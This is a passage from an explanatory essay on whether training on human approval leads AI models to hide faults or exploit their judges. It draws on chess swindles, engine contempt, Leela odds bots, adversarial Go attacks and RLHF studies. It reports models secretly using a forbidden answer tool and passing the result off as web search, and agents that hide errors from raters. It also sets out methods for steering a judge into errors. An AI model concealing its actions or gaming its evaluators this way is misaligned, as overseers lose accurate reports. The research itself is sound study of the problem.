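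Li and colleagues gave three small models questions to research and a tool that supplied the correct answers. They forbade the models to use the tool but did not enforce the rule, and they rewarded only the final answer. Before training, the models used the tool on less than 1% of questions. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they used it on nearly all of them and sometimes passed the result off as a normal web search. This doesn't show that the models preferred to act out of sight, because the tool was attractive simply for giving correct answers. In a role-playing test, where an agent could admit or conceal its own mistakes and motives, the same kind of training raised the rate of deception slightly in one model and lowered it in the other two.

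### Do developers fix only what they can see?

Engineers usually make things work by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that RLHF breaks this cycle. He imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults, but they also stop the software from reporting others, and customers suffer failures that the executive never hears about. RLHF likewise rewards an agent when a person sees no problem, so the agent will fix some problems and make the rest harder to see. Wentworth adds that the agent doesn't need to be very capable for this to happen, because selection alone favours places where people regularly overlook faults.

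A commenter argued that the essay sets up a false choice between a world where trial and error works and one where it fails. In the commenter's view, trial and error may work to any degree, and RLHF both fixes and hides problems. If people are safe once trial and error works well enough, research on RLHF might get it to that point. Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible problems anyway, because customers complain and engineers respond, so this research matters only in a narrow range of cases between easy success and certain failure. The commenter thought the range was wider and expected early research to produce better methods.

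Suppose a system has 100 faults and the judge can see 80 of them. After training, the judge sees only 10. If training fixed the other 70, then 30 faults remain, 20 of them hidden from the judge. If it fixed 30 and hid 40, then 70 remain, 60 of them hidden. The system has fewer faults than before in both cases, which supports the critic. But the judge sees 10 faults either way and cannot tell how many of the other 70 were fixed, which supports Wentworth.

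The objection therefore defeats the conclusion that work on RLHF is pointless, which rests on a guess about how rare the middle cases are, but it doesn't defeat the point about visibility. The CUDA example qualifies that point, because whether the agent hid its errors depended on how the judge interpreted a silent log. RLHF is not the only method with this problem. Wentworth expects companies to respond to complaints by collecting the bad cases and training them away, which also rewards a system for problems that nobody notices.

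### Hidden facts and hard ones

Lang and Forré distinguish a judge who lacks access to part of a run from one who can see all of it but can't work out what matters, such as whether a proof is correct. Wentworth illustrates the second case with a story about a medieval lord who watches a stranger make gunpowder. The lord sees the dung, coal and brimstone go into a hole but has no reason to expect an explosion.

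The theorem about inflation and overjustification applies to both kinds of judge, because its proof doesn't depend on why the judge errs. It assumes only that the judge gives the same estimate whenever the output is the same. If RLHF selects a convoluted argument over a better plain one, the judge must be overrating the convoluted argument more, or underrating it less, than the plain one.

Other results depend on facts being hidden. A perfect reasoner who sees only part of what happened may still be unsure about it, but one who sees a whole proof knows whether it is correct. A judge who can't follow the proof lacks skill or computing power, and the model doesn't represent that limit separately. Emmons says that such judges were part of the motivation, but "we don't say anything precise about this bounded rationality". The remedies also differ, since a fuller log would expose the failed installation,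 but more pages rarely help a judge who can't follow a proof.

The theory also gives no reason to expect agents to drift toward complexity as such. For example, the agent that discarded its error messages left a shorter and simpler log. Needless complexity helps an agent only if the judge overrates the result, as in the selection effect.

Lang and Forré's correction can sometimes work even when the judge sees everything but misunderstands some of it. In their example, a person reads four pieces of code in full and misses a security flaw in one of them. None of the four ratings then reflects the person's opinion of security flaws, so a reward model that rewards flaws fits the ratings as well as the correct one does. Adding a fifth piece, with a flaw the person notices, rules out the wrong reward model, even though the person still misses the first flaw. But the developers must know which flaw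 the person missed, so they need another way to find it. Lang and Forré suggest using what large AI models represent internally, but leave testing this to future work.

Emmons gives chess as an example where complexity resembles a hidden fact. Both players see the whole board, but a program that examines ten times as many continuations as a person may calculate the value of a position when the person cannot. Unlike a deleted error message, that value is something the person might work out with more time to think.

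## How do chess players and engines play for an opponent's mistakes?

A chess player who is losing needs the opponent to make a mistake and can try to make one more likely. Players call it a swindle when someone in a lost position tricks the opponent and escapes with a draw or a win. The opponent's role is like the judge's in earlier sections, except that a win through an opponent's mistake is a real win, while a judge's approval doesn't make a bad answer good. Swindling is therefore a respectable skill, and players and programmers have worked out in some detail when it is worth trying.

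### A draw from a lost position

In the US Championship of 1963–64, Larry Evans was losing with White against Samuel Reshevsky, who had an extra knight. Evans later wrote that instead of resigning, White "offered a little prayer". The game went on as follows:

1. Evans pushed a pawn on the edge of the board to a square where it could go no further.
2. Reshevsky gave check with his rook, and Evans moved his king into the corner.
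3. Reshevsky captured a pawn with his queen. White's king now had no safe square and his remaining pawns were stuck, so he could move only his queen and rook.
4. Evans put his queen beside Black's king, giving check, and the king took it.
5. Evans gave check with his rook. If Reshevsky captured it, White would have no legal move, which is stalemate and counts as a draw. If he didn't, the rook would go on checking him forever.

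The players agreed to a draw, and Evans finished second in the tournament. Reshevsky's mistake was capturing the pawn. He could have pulled his queen back instead, answered White's next move by offering to exchange queens, and kept his extra knight.

Evans's trap could have caught anyone who took the pawn, but Luděk Pachman, playing in Havana in 1965, designed one around what his opponent would think, which would be called aiming in an AI agent. When he saw that his position was ruined, he had over an hour for his next 13 moves. He let his clock run down to three minutes before setting the trap, so that his move would look like a hurried blunder. His opponent glanced at the clock, thought for no more than 30 seconds, fell into the trap and lost.

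Famous swindles are weak evidence of how often the method works, because people mostly remember the successes. One failure that people do remember is a 1957 game in which David Bronstein set a series of elegant traps from a completely lost position. Bogdan Śliwa avoided them all and won.

### Why the loser wants complications

Suppose a player with a won game makes a mistake that gives up the win on one difficult move in 20, but on only one easy move in 100. The chance of at least one such mistake is 64% over 20 difficult moves and 18% over 20 easy ones. The losing side therefore wants its opponent to face difficult moves. Its own mistakes matter little, since a loss counts the same however it happens.

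A player who is winning wants to exchange pieces, because doing so usually preserves the advantage and often removes the opponent's threats. If Reshevsky had exchanged queens, Evans would have had no queen to sacrifice.

Complications can also make a bad position worse. The grandmaster John Nunn distinguishes "grim defence", which means defending patiently, from "create confusion", which may mean giving up material to complicate the position. He warns that players panic too early far more often than too late. If patient defence would save the game 30% of the time, a trick that works 20% of the time is a bad choice. Similarly, in the approval formula for AI agents, being hard to judge helps an agent most when it is usually wrong, and can hurt it when it is usually right.

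### Why ordinary search has no reason to set traps

A conventional chess program uses minimax search. It searches through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on, then picks the move with the best result if the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program. *Giraffe* (2015), a paper on a chess engine trained by reinforcement learning, points out that this assumption can fail against a weak player. A move may lead to a better position unless the opponent finds an extremely complicated reply. Such a move could be right against a weak player, but a minimax program assumes that the opponent will find the reply.

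If the program could search to the end of the game, it would score every move in a lost position as a loss and have no reason to prefer Evans's pawn move to any other. Jansen (1990), in *Problematic Positions and Speculative Play*, observed that no move can in theory turn a lost position into a draw or a win, so commentators who call a move in a lost position excellent must be referring to its psychological effect. Real programs usually can't search that far. They estimate the value of the positions they reach, so they do prefer some lost positions to others, but they still assume that the opponent will reply well.

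For endgames with few pieces, programmers have worked backward from the final positions to find the correct result of every position. They store these results in a tablebase, so a program can look them up instead of estimating. In the 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne played two games against Belle, a program with a tablebase for king and queen against king and rook. Browne had the queen and could force a win in 31 moves, but Belle could claim a draw if he took more than 50. The first game was a draw, and Browne won the second on the 50th move.

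When several moves delayed the loss equally well, Belle apparently chose among them at random. Haworth, in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, shows how a model of a fallible opponent could have broken those ties. It supposes that the winning player picks a move in proportion to

1 / aᶜ

where a is the number of moves still needed after it and c is the player's competence. A player with c = 0 moves at random. With c = 20, a player choosing between moves that leave 10 and 12 moves to go picks the better one about 97% of the time. If the choice is between 20 and 21, the figure drops to 73%, so a defender does well to offer mistakes that are only slightly worse than the right move.

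Haworth estimates a player's skill, c, from the player's own moves. The calculation starts with six equally likely values from 0 to 50 and, after each of Browne's moves, raises the probability of the values that fit it. This gives Browne a c of roughly 20. In the second game, Belle had a choice of equally good moves four times, but only once picked the one most likely to slow Browne down. Picking that move every time would have gained Belle about 0.3 of a move, and since Browne had no moves to spare, Haworth thinks Belle might have drawn that game too. The best choice also depends on the opponent's skill. In one of the four positions, one rook move was better against poor players and another was better against players with c above 6.3.

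*Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) tested the idea on people in the same endgame. Jansen studied how they played it and wrote a program that chose its defensive moves based on what he found. People made larger errors on average against this program than against a standard tablebase program. The result covers only one small endgame, but it shows that a program can make its opponent's errors larger by choosing which positions the opponent faces.

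Knowing that an opponent is weak can also be a reason to avoid risk. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for a form of chess in which players see only part of the board. In one position, Obscuro had a tactic that would win immediately at least half the time against any opponent, but would leave it well behind if it failed. Against a weak player, a slower endgame would probably have been a safer way to win. Obscuro plays the tactic anyway, because its designers deliberately left out a model of the opponent. Like most programs that beat the best humans, it looks for a strategy close to equilibrium, which gives even a perfect opponent little to exploit.

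### Contempt

Chess engines have long had a simpler way to allow for a weaker opponent, a setting called contempt that lowers the value they give a draw. Engines measure a position in pawns, so +1.00 means an advantage worth about one pawn, and they normally count a draw as 0. With contempt of 0.25, a draw counts as −0.25. An engine that rates its position at −0.10 would normally accept a draw by repeating moves, since 0 is better than −0.10. With contempt it plays on, because −0.10 is better than −0.25. At −0.30, it would still take the draw.

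When Marco Costalba first added contempt to the engine Stockfish, the change only made the engine avoid draws, and he called it "very crude and very basic" (Costalba, 2012). A negative setting makes the engine look for draws. AI models that write chess engines have come up with something similar. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), Claude Opus 5 changed its engine after some training games so that, when the engine was at least 2.5 pawns behind, it counted a draw as being 1.2 pawns ahead. In a later game, the engine tried to repeat moves in a lost position.

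The engine Komodo got its contempt setting after a tournament in Leiden, where it nearly accepted a draw against a much weaker program because it evaluated its own position as slightly worse. Don Dailey, one of its programmers, then measured the setting's effect in *The importance of contempt*. He had several versions of Komodo each play about 9,500 games against an opponent about 270 points weaker on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess.

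| Value of a draw, in pawns | Komodo's score | Share of games that ended in a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 19.9% |
| −0.10 | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| −0.20 | 85.2% | 17.1% |
| −0.30 | 85.5% | 16.1% |
| −0.40 | 84.7% | 16.5% |

These figures also determine the wins and losses, because a draw counts as half a win. Between the first row and the fourth, wins rose from about 74% to 77%, while losses stayed at a little over 6%, so nearly all the draws Komodo avoided became wins. The differences among the last three rows could be due to chance. Dailey called contempt "nothing more than a calculated gamble" on being the better player. He found that even a draw value of −0.10 made Komodo at least five Elo points weaker against an equal opponent.

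### Avoiding draws and seeking complexity

An engine that only penalizes draws may reach complicated positions because it avoids repeating moves, and the game then continues until someone makes a mistake. But it doesn't directly favor complexity, and would choose a simple position just as readily if it rated that position highly.

Later versions of contempt came closer to making engines prefer complex positions. According to ChessBase's *Engine parameters*, Komodo's contempt setting discourages piece exchanges as well as draws. It raises the engine's estimate of its own position more in the opening than in the endgame, so an exchange reduces that bonus by bringing the endgame nearer.

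The same guide recommends a setting of zero against opponents of nearly equal strength and at least 25 hundredths of a pawn against any human, "even if he is the World Champion". It suggests 50 against grandmasters, 75 against masters and 100 against strong amateurs. A rough rule is to subtract the opponent's rating from 3400 and divide by 15, which gives 60 for a grandmaster rated 2500. When Komodo starts without one of its knights, about 3.5 pawns behind, the guide recommends a third of the deficit, or 117.

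In *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625*, Stéphane Nicolet (2017) took a similar approach with a version of Stockfish meant to stay in a complicated middlegame, even a slightly risky one, rather than simplify into a drawn endgame. With contempt set to 40, Stockfish's lead over an older version, Stockfish 7, grew from 121 to 154 Elo points over 20,000 games.

The Stockfish team removed the contempt option in 2021. By then the engine had begun to evaluate positions with a neural network instead of hand-written rules. Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*, reported that the team had tried hard to make contempt work with the network, "but nothing really worked". In tests of more than 100,000 games, the engine without the option performed about as well as the previous version, though contempt was never supposed to help against an equal opponent.

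Some users welcomed the removal of Stockfish's contempt setting. Madeleine Birchfield argued in *Stockfish no longer has contempt* (2021) that it had inflated scores by 0.24 pawns, misleading the many people who use Stockfish to analyse their own games. Another participant defended the setting as a cunning way to exploit Stockfish's superiority, which was greater when more pieces were on the board. Both can be right, because the scores that work best against a weaker opponent are not accurate estimates of the position.

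Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) uses a neural network to predict the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 2023 its developers added a form of contempt that adjusts all three chances to fit the difference between the players' ratings. Suppose that against an equal opponent, a quiet move gives even chances with 90% draws, while a sharp move gives 30% wins, 30% draws and 40% losses. Counting a draw as half a win, the quiet move scores 50% on average and the sharp one 45%. Against a much weaker opponent, the quiet move might give 17% wins and 80% draws, scoring 57%, while the sharp one might give 60% wins and 20% draws, scoring 70%. The engine would therefore prefer the sharp move against the weaker opponent, although the setting contains no explicit preference for sharpness. The developers also suggested values for this setting in games where Lc0 starts a piece down.

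In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes using WDL contempt to prepare openings. When he set the opponent's rating 400 points below Leela's, the engine suggested an outrageous idea that players had almost never tried. He writes that Stockfish and Komodo would abandon such a plan and try to reach a worse but defensible endgame. He also questions the assumption that weaker opponents call for wilder play, because that depends on the strengths of both players. One reader who entered a rating of 1800 found that Leela moved its king into the open between moves 5 and 8. Sadler replied that low ratings could cause problems in that version.

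A rating gap measures how much better one player is on average, but it doesn't show which positions the weaker player will misplay. For example, a beginner with a king and queen against a bare king may be as sure to win as a world champion, despite the gap in their ratings. Lowering the value of a draw or adding a bonus for keeping pieces doesn't supply this information either. To play for mistakes directly, an engine would need information about which positions produce them.

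### Where people blunder

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) searched records of real games for positions where players are likely to make mistakes. The researchers started with about 200 million games between amateurs on an internet chess server and about 1 million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They kept only positions with six pieces or fewer, including kings and pawns, because tablebases give the correct result of each one, which serves as a gold label. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. They left out lost positions, where a player can't blunder. That left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

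Their main measure of difficulty is the blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders:

blunder potential = number of blunders ÷ number of legal moves

If a player has 20 legal moves and 18 throw away the win, the blunder potential is 0.9. A player who moved at random would blunder 90% of the time. Real players do much better, and a simple formula roughly fits their results. If β is the blunder potential and a player is k times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, then

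chance of a blunder = β ÷ (k − (k − 1)β)

The best fit was k = 15 for the amateurs and k = 100 for the top players. By this formula, amateurs blunder about 6% of the time when half the moves are blunders and 38% of the time when nine tenths are. Top players blunder 1% and 8% of the time. So a top player in the more dangerous position is more likely to blunder than an amateur in the safer one. In the records, players rated 2700, among the best in the world, also blundered more often when nine tenths of the moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when three tenths were.

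Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, raising a position's blunder potential by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the points. The amateur games gave each player three minutes in total, and players with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less often than players who had over a minute left but faced positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher.

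Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder. They used 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the program knew | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential only | 73% |
| All measures of the position's difficulty | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

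Once the program had the measures of difficulty, adding ratings and time did not improve its predictions of blunders. Skill still matters, since a player rated 1800 will almost always beat one rated 1200, because small differences per move add up over a whole game. Among different players in exactly the same position, ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

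This is good evidence that human errors cluster in states that a program can identify in advance. The program used the blunder potential, which few agents could compute because it requires knowing the right answer. But people without a tablebase could also identify error-prone positions to some extent. Anderson and colleagues showed 720 visitors to chess forums pairs of positions and asked in which one the player had blundered. The visitors were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program on the same kind of question.

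The results also show that a position can be dangerous without looking complicated. All of the positions had six pieces or fewer, and some were hard because only one move was safe. In those positions, players blundered more often when the wrong moves were hard for the opponent to punish, presumably because such moves look better than they are. An engine that avoids trading pieces would miss these chances to induce a blunder.

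Anderson and colleagues studied the positions in which players err, but left open whether stronger players, besides avoiding blunders themselves, steer the game toward positions with a higher blunder potential for their opponents.

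## Can a program learn to seek positions where its opponent errs?

The contempt setting lets a chess engine allow for a weaker opponent, but it doesn't account for which positions that opponent will misplay. Since 2024, volunteers from the Leela Chess Zero project have built programs that learn this from games. They play odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. A program that starts without its queen has a lost position before the first move.

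### Learning from human-like opponents

The first odds programs were ordinary Leela networks with a high contempt setting. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that the version playing without a knight won 178 games, drew two and lost none against people who had one minute plus a second per move. It did less well in slower games, because extra time helps the human more than the program. The method also worked less well as the handicap grew. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), a network playing without its bishops seemed to play as if they were still on the board, and neglected the pawn weaknesses their absence created.

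The developers therefore trained new networks for odds chess. In *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, Marcogio9 (2024) describes further training existing Leela networks on games between the contempt version, playing without a knight, and an engine that imitates strong human players. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network was trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games. Kolby Mcgowan, another developer, explains in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns how to play a piece down with one colour and how people play with the other, which helps the program find moves that people are likely to miss.

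For any position, a Leela network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the game's result. Suppose the network would lose from either of two positions against perfect play, but human-like opponents win 95% of games from the first and only 60% from the second. Training on the results teaches the network to rate the second position higher, although nobody has labelled it as difficult for opponents. Such ratings can be far from the result under perfect play. In *LeelaQueenOdds*, the developer notune warns that the queen-odds network is useless for analysing normal chess because it rates its starting position, without a queen, as completely equal.

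Leela learned this tendency from the results of past games. It used one of the new networks to play 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus ten seconds per move. It won 14, drew two and lost two. In three earlier knight-odds matches against grandmasters, the engine Komodo Dragon had won three of 21 games and lost ten. But some of the improvement is unrelated to human error, because the new networks had also learned how to play openings with a piece missing.

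### Freezing the opponent's replies

A change to Leela's search gives clearer evidence. To choose a move, Leela builds a tree of possible continuations. Each visit starts at the current position, follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, and has the network evaluate it. At every position along the way, the standard search follows the move with the highest value of

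Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. P is the probability the network gives the move, n is the number of visits to that move, N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. At first, the second term steers the search toward moves with a high P. As visits add up, that term shrinks and the search concentrates on the moves with the best results. The search chooses moves this way for both players, so the longer it runs, the stronger the simulated opponent becomes.

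Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed what happens on the opponent's turns:

1. When it is the program's own turn, the search works in the standard way throughout.
2. When it is the opponent's turn, the search also starts in the standard way, but only for a small, fixed number of visits to that position.
3. At that limit, the search records how it has divided its visits among the opponent's replies, and freezes those proportions.
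4. On every later visit, it picks a reply at random in the frozen proportions, however good or bad the replies have turned out to be.

The settings that notune recommends for queen odds freeze the replies after 32 or 40 visits, in searches of 12,000 or 15,000 positions.

Suppose the program is a queen down and can play a quiet move that wins 20% of the time whatever the opponent does. It can also set a trap. The natural reply to the trap gives the program a 90% chance of winning, but the correct reply, which is hard to see, leaves it only 5%. In the first 40 visits, the search tries the natural reply 30 times and the correct one 10 times. If it freezes those proportions, it estimates the trap's chance of winning at 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 5%, or about 69%, and the program sets the trap. A standard search would discover that the correct reply is stronger and spend nearly all its later visits there.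 Its estimate for the trap would fall toward 5%, and the program would play the quiet move.

Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against the same opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with standard search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Extra search makes the standard program's own moves more accurate, but it also finds better replies for the opponent, including many that a real opponent would miss, so the program gives up on moves that would have worked. By 20,000 positions, this harm outweighs the gain in accuracy, and Joshi observes that the program starts to play like an engine for normal chess. With search-contempt, the imagined opponent stays as weak as it was after the first few visits, so further search only improves the program's plans against that opponent.

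Joshi names neither the opponent nor the number of games, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. But the Leela developers had already run into the same problem, and had limited the standard search to about 800 positions at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds to get the best results. Joshi also reports that the programs gained about 150 Elo points against people online after switching to search-contempt.

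Search-contempt is a form of aiming, since a different model of the opponent would change the program's moves at once, without further training.

Joshi also had the program play itself at normal chess, freezing replies after five visits. In one game, White could have kept the position level with a rook move but instead pushed a pawn, reaching a position worth −0.82 for White on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. The network had first estimated that position at 0.004, almost exactly even. The search chose the pawn push because a shallow look at the resulting position was badly wrong. According to Joshi, the method "actively seeks out positions which the network is bad at evaluating". The standard search produced about one decisive game for every 20 draws, while freezing replies after five visits produced at least as many decisive games as draws.

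Search-contempt finds errors made by its own model of the opponent. These match human errors only if the model plays like a human, and models of human play are improving. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Buffett, 2026) compares three models that predict people's moves, two of which also account for the time left on the clock.

If the replies are frozen too early, the program overlooks simple refutations and blunders. Mcgowan describes a later version that divides its visits between standard search, which catches most of these blunders, and sampling from the frozen replies. In a long enough search, even this version refutes its own tricks and stops trying them.

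### Results against people

Before search-contempt, a strong grandmaster with plenty of time could still beat Leela at knight odds. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin played eight slow games against it. Leela searched 20,000 positions per move, according to *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Naphth, 2025). The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records two wins for Benjamin, one for Leela and five draws.

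In fast games, the later versions beat nearly everyone. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, played 16 blitz games at knight odds in 2025, winning one, drawing two and losing 13. Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* notes that his peers had done worse. Players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Nakamura then lost a match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

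A match in Jerusalem in November 2025 tested whether people would keep the advantage of an extra rook if they had time to think. Each person had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it started a rook down. With that handicap, Leela performed at a rating of about 2321, roughly the level of a FIDE Master, against opponents whose average rating was 2166.

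Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess, the website that hosted the games. Lichess bases accuracy on how much each move reduces a player's winning chances, so anyone who keeps a won position to the end will score highly. The losses are more informative, because some players lost with an accuracy of 90% to 92%. Most of Leela's wins came from deep complications rather than obvious blunders, and the five people who beat it did so by simplifying into a winning endgame.

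In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the engine programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objects that blitz results are weak evidence, since anyone can overlook something simple at that speed. Kaufman agrees that the programs would perform several hundred points lower in long games, but says that titled players rarely accept long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in such games. The Jerusalem result partly addresses Whittington's objection, at least for a rook handicap.

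Another participant in that discussion argues that these programs must be inducing errors, because they could not win or even draw without them. That doesn't quite follow, because people make mistakes in any long game, and a much stronger player can take advantage of them without causing them. Kaufman attributes the losses partly to tactical blunders and partly to being outplayed in general. Joshi's comparison is better evidence of steering, because the two searches differ in how they treat the opponent's replies.

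Leela's play also suggests that it steers toward positions where its opponent is likely to err. The Lichess blog post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows it retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this worsened its position, and choosing pawn structures that few people have ever played. Sadler writes that in odds chess, good moves matter much less than creating and keeping tension, and that the side giving odds may even have to sacrifice more pawns. Evans's old stalemate trick works too. One amateur who had played about 1,400 games against the programs told Kaufman that he easily fell for stalemates in endgames he was winning.

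Blocked positions can cause errors too, not just wild ones. In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against a version of Leela Chess Zero that gives up its queen for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that at least nine international masters and several grandmasters tried. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, succeeded, by 20 points to 14. Leela often went for blocked positions, where people struggled to make progress without giving back some of their extra material. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

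### Go programs that beat a superhuman opponent

The odds programs exploit players much weaker than themselves, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained weak Go programs to exploit a much stronger one, KataGo. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any human. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

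Their attacking program began with a random network, played only against fixed versions of KataGo, and learned from its own moves and the results. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to the network's internal workings. It first faced an early, weak version. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers switched it to a later version or let KataGo search further.

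The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Another attacker, trained against the repaired KataGo, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The attacker won all 1,048 games when the repaired KataGo played without search, and 96% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make it clearly superhuman. Against the original KataGo with ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a home computer, it won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the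 game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The attacker loses to amateur Go players. The ring is a simple shape that beginners can learn to defend, but KataGo misjudges it. A position can therefore be hard for one judge but easy for another that is much weaker overall.

The attacker's skill was also specific to its opponent. Against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, it won only 6% and 3.5% of its games, partly because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than theirs. The underlying weakness was more general. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

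### Defences that stopped only the old attack

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to protect such programs, training new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with dangerous rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer. Most strong Go programs use a different kind of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and this might have explained why they misjudged large rings.

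| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | A "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | A long ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
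| Nine rounds of training | The same long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently to take one back. The rules then forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. The attack took 6% as much computing power to train as the KataGo network it beat.

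After the nine rounds of practice against known attacks, the final defender beat every earlier attacker when given a modest amount of search. But it had not learned a general rule about rings. An attacker could beat it by slightly changing the rings' shape, even though to a person the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to defend against.

The defences still helped somewhat. The separately trained attacker hardly ever won once the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if researchers can find attacks using less computing power.

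### How an opponent differs from a judge

A judge is an easier target than an opponent in one respect, because a judge is less likely to discover a mistake. A chess player who misses a tactic usually finds out from the result and can learn from it. The amateur who kept falling for stalemates says he now sees them coming, and KataGo's developer added the attackers' positions to its training. Someone who approves a wrong answer may never find out. The approval goes into the training data as if it were correct, and the agent can benefit from the same error again.

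A judge also has options that a chess player lacks. The player must move before time runs out, however confusing the position is. A judge can take longer, ask for a simpler answer or refuse to decide, as the raters could in the method of Christiano and colleagues. The winners in Jerusalem had to find a way to simplify the game against an opponent that was trying to keep it complicated, but a judge can reject whatever it can't follow. Automatic judges that must score every answer and raters who have to meet a quota don't have this protection.

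These programs were designed to exploit weakness. The Leela developers picked opponents that make human mistakes, and Wang and colleagues let their attacker query its victim's network before each move. An agent in RLHF usually can't query a model of its judge while it works. Still, training against a fixed reward model resembles the Go experiments, because the agent tries many outputs on a target that doesn't change and repeats whatever succeeds. An attacker can also exploit weakness without looking ahead. One that Tseng and colleagues trained still won 13% of its games with its own search switched off, so its network contained some of what it had learned about the defender's weakness.

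## Does training on human approval make a model's errors harder to catch?

Unlike the developers of the Go attackers and the Leela odds programs, developers who use RLHF want a model to win approval by being right. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF still makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to spot. Their evaluators spent about 150 hours judging the model's work.

### Two tasks and three rewards

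The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages that average about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). Wen and colleagues reduced the four possible answers to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer, which served as the gold label.

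The coding task came from APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every supplied test. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

Both models were small, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for coding. The researchers first taught them to imitate good answers, then trained them by reinforcement learning, with a different reward in each of three experiments:

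- **Reading, task-specific reward:** a reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers to QuALITY questions and the arguments for them.
- **Reading, general reward:** a reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies and choose the better one.
- **Coding:** a program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

The coding reward stood in for a human judge because the researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly checked a program by writing simple tests, 2.4 on average. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Passing the full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts.

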